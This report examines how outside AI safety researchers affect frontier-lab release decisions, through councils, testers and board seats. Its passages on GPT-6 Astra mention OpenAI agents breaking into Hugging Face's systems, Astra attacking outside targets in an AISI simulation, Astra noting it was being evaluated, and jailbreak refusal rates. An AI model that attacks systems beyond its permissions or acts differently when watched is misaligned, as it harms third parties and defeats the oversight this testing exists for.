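# How academic AI safety researchers influence deployment through advisory roles, officeholding and institutional ties

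## Who outside researchers are and where they can affect a release

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm, through misuse or their own behaviour, and how to prevent it. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. The rest happens in universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies, and some of the people who work there also help decide what the companies release and on what terms. They sit on advisory councils and boards, test models before launch, take temporary government posts, and write reports and codes that lawmakers draw on.

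In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside researcher is someone whose main post is at a university, non-profit institute or public body rather than at a frontier lab. Deployment means making a model or feature available to the company's own staff or to the public, and it includes the limits the company places on its use. A release decision is a decision to release, delay, restrict or cancel a model or feature.

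The field does not separate inside from outside researchers very sharply. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers using a list of 35 labs that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as university centres, non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, has contributors who are closer to the definition used here. They include people at Berkeley, Oxford and Maastricht universities and at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AISI is the report's secretariat.

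### One model's path from training to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Most of what follows comes from the company's own published account of the weeks before the release.

OpenAI trained Astra on filtered data and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out strategies and training strengthens the ones that work. Tests of dangerous capabilities began well before launch because the results determine what the company must do next. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two capability levels. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, the company also needs safeguards during development.

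On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached the Critical level. It would expand testing, slow development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also treated its own staff as users to protect against. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored the model's use of tools, and made new versions pass alignment tests (which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) before employees could use them as coding agents.

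By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). This meant that with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they had the model try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

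OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), it refused 91.5% of requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate automated systems check conversations for misuse and for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Outside organisations tested the model and its safeguards during the same period.

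In the internal review that followed, staff wrote a confidential report on the safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders that can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document the company published with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, the confidential report informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. A board committee oversees the process. Accounts differ on how well staffed the internal side was that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of the split, and OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team.

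When OpenAI released Astra, it reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. When asked to write a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An adviser who changed only the eligibility rules for that programme would therefore have changed the deployment a great deal without affecting the launch date.

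After launch, OpenAI's monitoring can pause or end a task, though the company concedes that harmful actions may occur before it steps in. OpenAI also warns that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Where each channel enters

Outside researchers can reach this process at several points, and what is still open to change differs from one to the next.

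| Step | What is still open | Outside channel |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Which risks a company must assess and report | Expert panels; academics in temporary government posts |
| Choice of threats and product policies | Which harms to test for, which safeguards to build | Advisory councils |
| Tests of a near-final model | Whether claims about capabilities and safeguards hold up | University and non-profit testers; government testing |
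| Internal review and decision | Release, delay, restriction or cancellation | Board seats |
| Access limits and monitoring | Who gets which features, and whether to tighten the limits | Councils, testers, government institutes and boards |

Expert panels work furthest from any particular model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Such work affects a company once a legislature or regulator has turned some of it into obligations. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers subjects including risk assessment, incident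 response and input from external experts. Similarly, an academic in a government post has no place in a company's own process but has some say over what the state asks of it.

An advisory council gets involved early in a release. OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council commented on biological attack scenarios that the company uses to decide what to test and which safeguards to build. Testers come in much later, when there is a model to examine and little time left before launch. Private security firms, which this report does not count as outside researchers, also test at this stage and compete for the same few days of access.

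Of these channels, only a board seat can give a researcher formal authority to stop a release from within the company. A government can have its own legal powers. Everyone else has to persuade someone who can make the decision.

### Why companies hold most of the knowledge

Outside researchers need evidence to be persuasive, and most of it belongs to the companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the developer has: logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports, the data and methods used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test scores.

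For Astra's launch, OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, to estimate how often the model would misbehave at work. It found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No university has a comparable set of tasks. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The searchers could also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which ordinary users see.

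Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought at high volume for two of them. Apollo had never had that access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so for some measures it had to compare Astra with an older model. It found little misbehaviour, but Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the model was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, in so short a time, the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction.

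Money is part of the explanation. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, the same amount that Google alone spent on DeepMind. It adds that frontier work increasingly relies on proprietary data that universities cannot get on comparable terms.

Even with less data, outside testers can find weaknesses that a company's own tests miss by trying a new idea. In OpenAI's own trap tests, based on an earlier incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems, Astra never went after the forbidden targets. AISI, an outside body, built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet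 access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. The model often suspected that the setting was simulated, so neither figure is a forecast of real behaviour.

### What the published research looks like

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure the imbalance in the research literature. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint work twice, they split the credit by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked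 at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations.

On that basis the universities wrote far more and the companies were cited far more.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |

Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. Within safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. In a wider count, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also attributes more papers to academia than to industry, with 4,851 from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 in industry. Output per institution was nearly equal, at about eight papers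 in academia and nine in industry.

Company safety papers also differ in subject from university ones. They concentrate on alignment and testing, mostly before deployment, while universities give more weight to ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about what happens once people use the products. Papers on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. The sample had no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. More recent growth does not seem to have closed the gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it covers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, and finds that evidence from deployed systems and from audits remains rare.

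*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), which is peer-reviewed, reports the same finding from the same sample. But citations measure attention, and a much-cited paper may be wrong. The sample leaves out non-profits and all universities outside the United States. It also misses an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead is probably larger than reported. The 2025 text is inconsistent about which language model sorted the papers, which is a reason to trust the totals more than the split by subject.

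More seriously, the count excludes system cards. OpenAI's card for Astra reports tests drawn from real conversations, including tests of emotional reliance among users under 18, which is close to the subject on which the sample has no papers. So the 4% describes only what companies put into papers. They may know much more, but that offers little reassurance to an outsider who has to advise on a launch.

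### How influence can be shown

If companies hold most of the evidence about their models, they also hold most of the evidence about why they changed them. It helps to sort claims of influence into four grades:

- An acknowledged change is one that the decision-maker says in writing it made because of outside advice.
- A change with several causes followed outside advice, but other causes were present that would have been enough to produce it.
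- Advice that was not followed is on record, and the product or rule went ahead without it.
- No judgement is possible where confidentiality hides the advice, the decision or the reasons.

An invented example shows how easily one grade can be mistaken for another. A company plans to launch a companion chatbot for adults on 1 June. On 4 May its advisory council warns in writing that users may become dependent on the chatbot and asks for a postponement. On 11 May engineers discover that the age check admits one in five test accounts set up to represent 15-year-olds. Company policy forbids a launch with a faulty age check. The company postpones the launch to 1 September.

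The delay had several causes. The faulty age check would have delayed the launch even if the council had not objected. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have launched on time despite the objection if the age check had worked. A council member could still sincerely believe that the council won the delay, because the objection came first and the company did what the council wanted.

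Further facts could change that. Suppose the engineers repair the age check by 1 July and the company still waits until September. The objection could explain the extra two months, but so could a crowded marketing calendar. A limit on session length that the council had requested would be better evidence, because a faulty age check gives no reason to add one. If the company credited the council in a written statement, the case would count as an acknowledged change. If the company had fixed the age check in a week and launched on 1 June with nothing else altered, the advice would not have been followed. And if the members had signed confidentiality agreements and the company said only that the product "wasn't ready", outsiders could not grade the case.

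Astra's delay had several causes, and no outside adviser appears among them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says two developments made stronger safeguards urgent. These were the incident with its agents that affected the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards at the Critical level. Outsiders may also have pressed for caution, but the delay is not evidence that they succeeded.

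OpenAI acknowledges one modest change from outside advice in the same launch. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, and it credits them with helping to define its threat models and lengthen its list of possible safeguards, as part of its plans for future models that may reach the Critical level in biology. The company says it also sought feedback from trusted third parties on the scenarios behind Astra's present biological safeguards. It does not describe that feedback, and it keeps the scenarios secret for fear of helping an attacker. This may well be the right policy, but it means that nobody outside can tell whether the reviewers changed anything.

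Acknowledgement is also imperfect evidence of influence. A company gains from seeming to listen, so it may credit advisers for decisions it had already made, and it has little reason to publish advice it rejected. Influence can also go unrecorded when an adviser's remark shapes a plan before anyone writes the plan down. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo had made a similar point about its own results, which were already in the card. OpenAI's change log gives no reason for the revision, and the similarity is not enough to credit Apollo with it.

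## Company advisory councils that have no vote

A company consults its advisory council but need not follow its advice. The company chooses at least the first members and decides which plans they see and when. Members normally keep their main jobs and meet the company's staff a few times a year.

Companies give similar names to bodies with different powers. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council consists of company staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the company's board and can stop a release. Meta's Oversight Board has outside members who make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The councils described below also had outside members, but they could only advise.

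### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

In 2025 OpenAI began consulting specialists in mental health, child development and human-computer interaction about ChatGPT. On 2 September it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that a council of such specialists would advise on its products, research and policy, and that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". It introduced the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

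OpenAI's wellness council had eight members, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*. Most held university or hospital posts. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studies how online technologies affect mental health, and David Mohr directs a centre at Northwestern University that works on treating depression and anxiety with technology. These are not typical AI safety researchers, but the company had good reason to look outside that field, given the gap that Strauss and colleagues found in research on chatbot relationships. A later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six members, with no explanation for the difference.

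The council first met in person the week before the announcement, when members heard about OpenAI's current work and met the teams they would advise. OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations. The announcement gave the council no vote and no right to examine a product before launch. OpenAI promised to share "what comes out of this work" but did not commit to publishing the council's advice or replying to it.

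OpenAI acknowledges one change. Its parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. While building them, the company asked individual council members which controls to build first and how to word the warnings, and it says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. It had already decided to build the feature, so this was an easier test of the advisers' influence than adult mode.

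### The dispute over adult mode

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He also said the company had mitigated the "serious mental health issues" its products had raised. The post surprised OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's account of the council's first meeting does not mention the plan.

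OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025. That month, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT, as Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. OpenAI postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January, the company introduced age prediction, which estimates from an account's use whether its owner is a minor, worldwide.

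OpenAI also briefed the council on adult mode in January, three months after the public announcement. The members unanimously opposed it, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Better age checks would have partly addressed the second concern but not the first, which applied to adults as much as teenagers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

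In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again and gave no new date. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality, and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". The spokesperson did not mention the council in the statement, which is reprinted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported on the council's opposition. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal described a text-only mode, with no erotic images, audio or video. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

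### Why OpenAI shelved it

The council's objection was one of several reported reasons, and some of the others could have stopped the launch without it.

OpenAI's age-check system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI has around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate some 12 million would have passed as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. It could have made the system stricter, but that would have misclassified more adults as teenagers, and adult users were already complaining about this.

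The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers also struggled to filter out illegal scenarios produced by models trained on sexual material. Some employees doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with little upside, and The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer products and had closed Sora, its video app, earlier the same week. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* treats both decisions as part of a turn towards business customers.

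The change therefore had several causes. The order of events suggests that the council was not the main one, because OpenAI kept working on the feature after the January meeting and still said in March that it was coming.

One detail does suggest that the council influenced the decision. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The council's first argument gives a reason to study attachment, while faulty age checks and a new business strategy do not. But OpenAI's employees had raised similar worries, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so the idea may have come from them. The council may also have mattered mainly through the press. The report of its unanimous opposition appeared between the March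 delay and the final decision, so investors and staff could have read it before the decision was final.

The public knows about the advice from newspaper reports, not from anything the council published. If nobody had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's statement about priorities would have been the only explanation of the March delay, and outsiders could not have assessed the council's role.

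Adult mode had not returned by 6 September 2026, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that it had no launch date and that the old restrictions on erotic content still applied. In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that has stricter limits on sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). The council still existed in April, when Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative, described it as guiding OpenAI's work.

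### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, set up a board in 2018 to advise it on AI. Axon is not a frontier lab, but its board left a much fuller public record than OpenAI's council has.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) contains much of the record on Axon's ethics board. Axon picked the first members, and the board then suggested and ratified others. By 2019 it had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Several civil rights advocates had declined to join, in some cases because of the confidentiality agreements. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and some members gave the money to charity or refused it.

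The meetings usually lasted two days, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. Members questioned engineers and product managers in detail. They could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public, but they had to keep what they learned about unreleased or dropped products confidential. The board also obtained a set of operating principles in which Axon committed, among other things, to consult the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product.

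The board's first major subject was face recognition, which it concluded was not reliable enough for body cameras. It said that no one should consider using the technology until it was at least far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and genders. The board also wanted evidence of benefits and an open democratic decision in any place that adopted the technology. It asked Axon to reply publicly and to commit to not developing face-matching products.

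Axon agreed on 27 June 2019, the day the report appeared, as the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) records. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* notes that Axon said in a news release that it based the decision on the report. Smith said that Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", in line with the board's recommendation, according to Complex.

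Axon's pause on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that look for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list (*AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*, Ada Derana, 2025). In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready and was now resuming its evaluation. He described the Edmonton trial as early research rather than a product launch. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who had chaired Axon's advisory board, objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

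Before it disbanded, Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering the company's idea for a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a pilot would need. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan that the board had never considered. It would place the drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant camera surveillance. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023), board member Barry Friedman said he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required.

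Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had also broken its promise to consult them.

### Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed much sooner. The company announced it in 2019 and shut it down about a week later. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned against the appointments, and one member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned.

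The council closed too soon to show whether Google would have taken its advice. Its closure shows that even though a company can appoint whomever it likes, an advisory council may never start work if the other members and employees outside the council don't accept the appointments.

### What publication and resignation added

Axon's AI ethics board had asked for a public answer in 2019, and because Axon gave one, we can say with some confidence that the board's advice changed a product. The board's 2019 report was also published, so readers can judge the Edmonton trial against its conditions, such as equal accuracy across races and open local debate. The Markup found that Axon had removed the board's reports from its website. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that gave the board staff support and drafted its reports, had also made them available in *Reports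 of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

OpenAI's council has given outsiders nothing similar. If adult mode returns in a year with better age checks, outsiders will know that the council once opposed it, but not whether its members asked for limits on session length, warnings for vulnerable users, a ban on simulated romance or none of these.

The resignation statement disclosed the 8–4 vote and the breach of the promise to consult, information that Axon's board had not yet released because it was only starting to write its report on drones. The statement also drew press attention. Axon halted the project, but it is unclear how much the resignations contributed. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* presents the two events together, while Al-Sibai describes the halt as coming first and failing to satisfy the members. Axon was also facing wider criticism for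 proposing armed drones so soon after a massacre. The resignations were therefore at most one of several causes. If the halt came first, they can't have caused it, although the members' earlier protests might have.

The former members published a report in January 2023 recommending that any such drone meet thresholds for safety and accuracy, that local lawmakers approve its use, and that a human always make the decision to fire. But they had given up their access to the company. Axon had set up a new advisory council in September 2022, led by one of its own executives, and The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for it on Axon's website. In 2023 Axon said it was still exploring an armed drone and bought Sky-Hero, a maker of drones for military and police use, but it had no Taser drone for sale.

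Council members can warn the public by resigning, but each can do so only once, and resignations remove the people most willing to object. A member who expects the company to ignore their advice on one product might reasonably stay for the chance to improve the next, especially if it is something like parental controls, where the company is ready to listen.

### Design choices

Scholars of AI ethics boards divide board design into five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides, and what resources it has. The table compares the two councils that lasted long enough to give advice.

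| Design choice | Axon's board | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on AI products from the earliest stage | Advise, ask questions, help define healthy use |
| Legal structure | Advisory; written commitments from Axon | Advisory; OpenAI keeps responsibility for decisions |
| Membership | Axon chose the first members; the board ratified later ones | OpenAI chose the members |
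| Decisions | Non-binding votes | No voting procedure in the announcement |
| Resources | Fees, access to engineers, outside staff | Regular meetings with OpenAI's teams |

A duty to consult early would have helped OpenAI's council, because the chief executive had already promised the public the product it was advising on. By January a reversal would have embarrassed him. But Axon had committed in writing to consult its board early, and Smith ignored the commitment when he was in a hurry. Board members could use it to show that he had broken his word, but they could not enforce it.

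A company can give a separate ethics body some legal force by signing a contract to follow its decisions. If the company breaks the contract, though, it would usually have to pay compensation rather than obey. Rights written into a company's charter or attached to a special class of shares are easier to enforce, so few companies are likely to offer them, and neither Axon nor OpenAI did.

The dispute at Google was over the council's membership. A separate committee that took time to check candidates and test reactions might have avoided it, and a board that chooses its own later members is also harder for the company to steer. Seniority helps too, particularly when members can rely only on persuasion. But OpenAI's council had senior, well-qualified members and still did not win the argument in January.

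A council's rules for making decisions affect what outsiders can learn from it. Axon's board recorded a vote of 8–4, so outsiders know that a third of its members were prepared to let a limited pilot go ahead. The majority's later resignation is more informative because the board did not oppose every new police technology. In the OpenAI case, "unanimous" is a reporter's description of a meeting, and it is unclear whether anyone put a precise question to the members. They might all have opposed erotica in any form, or only a launch with the age checks as they stood.

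A board needs information as well as money. A company that supplies all the evidence can accidentally leave things out or bury them in long documents, so a board does better if it can question engineers directly and hire its own experts. Axon's board could question engineers directly and had outside staff to help with research. The published accounts don't show whether members of OpenAI's council saw the 12% error rate before they gave their opinion.

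Axon's council had the best design of the three by most of these measures and achieved the clearest result, but the company still bypassed it on the product its members cared about most. Better design probably improves the advice and makes it easier to see whether a company followed it, but a chief executive who does not want the advice can still go ahead without it.

### A comparison with drug regulation

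Outsiders don't know how often AI companies follow their councils' advice, because the companies don't publish the questions they ask or the answers they get. There are good figures for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public body that also takes non-binding advice. The FDA decides whether companies may sell a drug or medical device, and it can put a question to a committee of outside experts. The committee usually votes, and the agency then makes its own decision.

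*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 271 concerned the first approval of a product, 78 concerned a new use for an approved one, and 27 concerned safety measures, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, or about 83 meetings. The agency was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest, which were about 21 meetings, or one in eighteen of the total.

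The agency went against advice more often when the committee was divided. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. If the same pattern held at OpenAI, its council's reported unanimity would have made the company less likely to proceed in January.

Later findings on what happens after a committee votes no are somewhat different. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. One year after votes against new drugs, the agency had still not approved 88% of them. By November 2022, when some of the votes were more than a decade old, that figure had fallen to 67%. Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable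 one.

Many of those late approvals may have been sensible, since new trial results can resolve an old objection. But the FDA seldom called the committee back to consider the new evidence. Similarly, Axon accepted its board's advice against face recognition "at this time" and took up the technology again after the board was gone. OpenAI says it is waiting for research before it decides about adult mode. It will matter a good deal whether OpenAI shows the council that research and asks for its advice again.

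High agreement does not prove that the FDA's advisers were influential. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the agency, but they may also have predicted its decision, or the agency may have arranged the committee to suit a decision it preferred. The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice, and an agency can follow nearly all the advice it receives while seeking much less of it. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

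The FDA's position also differs from that of a company with an advisory council. It judges other firms' products, so it loses no sales when it refuses one, and it can legally keep a drug off the market. Its committees meet in public by law, with very few exceptions, and their votes are on record. When the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a nearly unanimous vote against it, the public could see that it had overruled its experts, and its reputation suffered. OpenAI was judging its own product in private and could expect to bear the cost of withholding it. There is no reason to assume that a company in that position would follow its advisers 78% or 88% of the time, and the published record is too thin to estimate the actual figure.

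## Board seats with power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can refuse a release, whereas the company's well-being council could only object to adult mode. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and a year later the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

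### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to let the business run itself while the nonprofit funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

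Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to oppose this version in return for commitments that his office and OpenAI set out in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Several of these commitments concern the committee.

The committee can require the company to add safeguards to a model or can halt the release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds cover a limited set of severe harms, so a chatbot that is no use for hacking or biology could pass them all and still be bad for users in distress. The committee does not have to show that the company has broken a rule before halting a release.

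Since the committee is part of the nonprofit, it has no automatic authority over a separate company. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send Bonta the contract and any material amendment to it. The memorandum defines the right by reference to OpenAI's earlier practice and to the board resolution of September 2024. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, points out that the resolution is not public. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many votes the committee needs to refuse a release, or whether a model needs the committee's approval or can be released unless the committee objects.

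When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The rule would give a director who held back a profitable model a strong answer to shareholders who complained about lost sales.

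The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and must not sit on the company's. Kolter, the chair, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. The committee can also look beyond board papers, because the company must give the Foundation free access to any staff, research or models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few outside researchers have a comparable right to a frontier lab's evidence; Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

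### Who can enforce them

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Users, employees, outside researchers and Kolter are not parties, although the memorandum names Kolter.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained very similar commitments. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

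The attorneys general can also act against the nonprofit's directors if they neglect its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could therefore intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would first have to find out that it had done so. The memorandum gives Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior people at the company and twice-yearly meetings with members of another Foundation committee, but it does not require the safety committee to report its decisions to him. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a change to the company's control or mission, but not to examine a release. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to insist on written records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

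The Foundation also keeps some freedom to alter the committee. It must give Bonta "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority, but there is no minimum period and it does not need his approval. Before it agrees to a change of control, by contrast, it must give him 21 days' notice and all the material facts. If he thought that a change took away most of the committee's power, he would have to challenge it under his general powers over charities.

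### What Kolter has said about the committee

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press article carried by Fortune, describes a panel of four, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Altman had left the panel in 2024. In an interview a few days after the agreements, Kolter said they largely confirmed powers the panel already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

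He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

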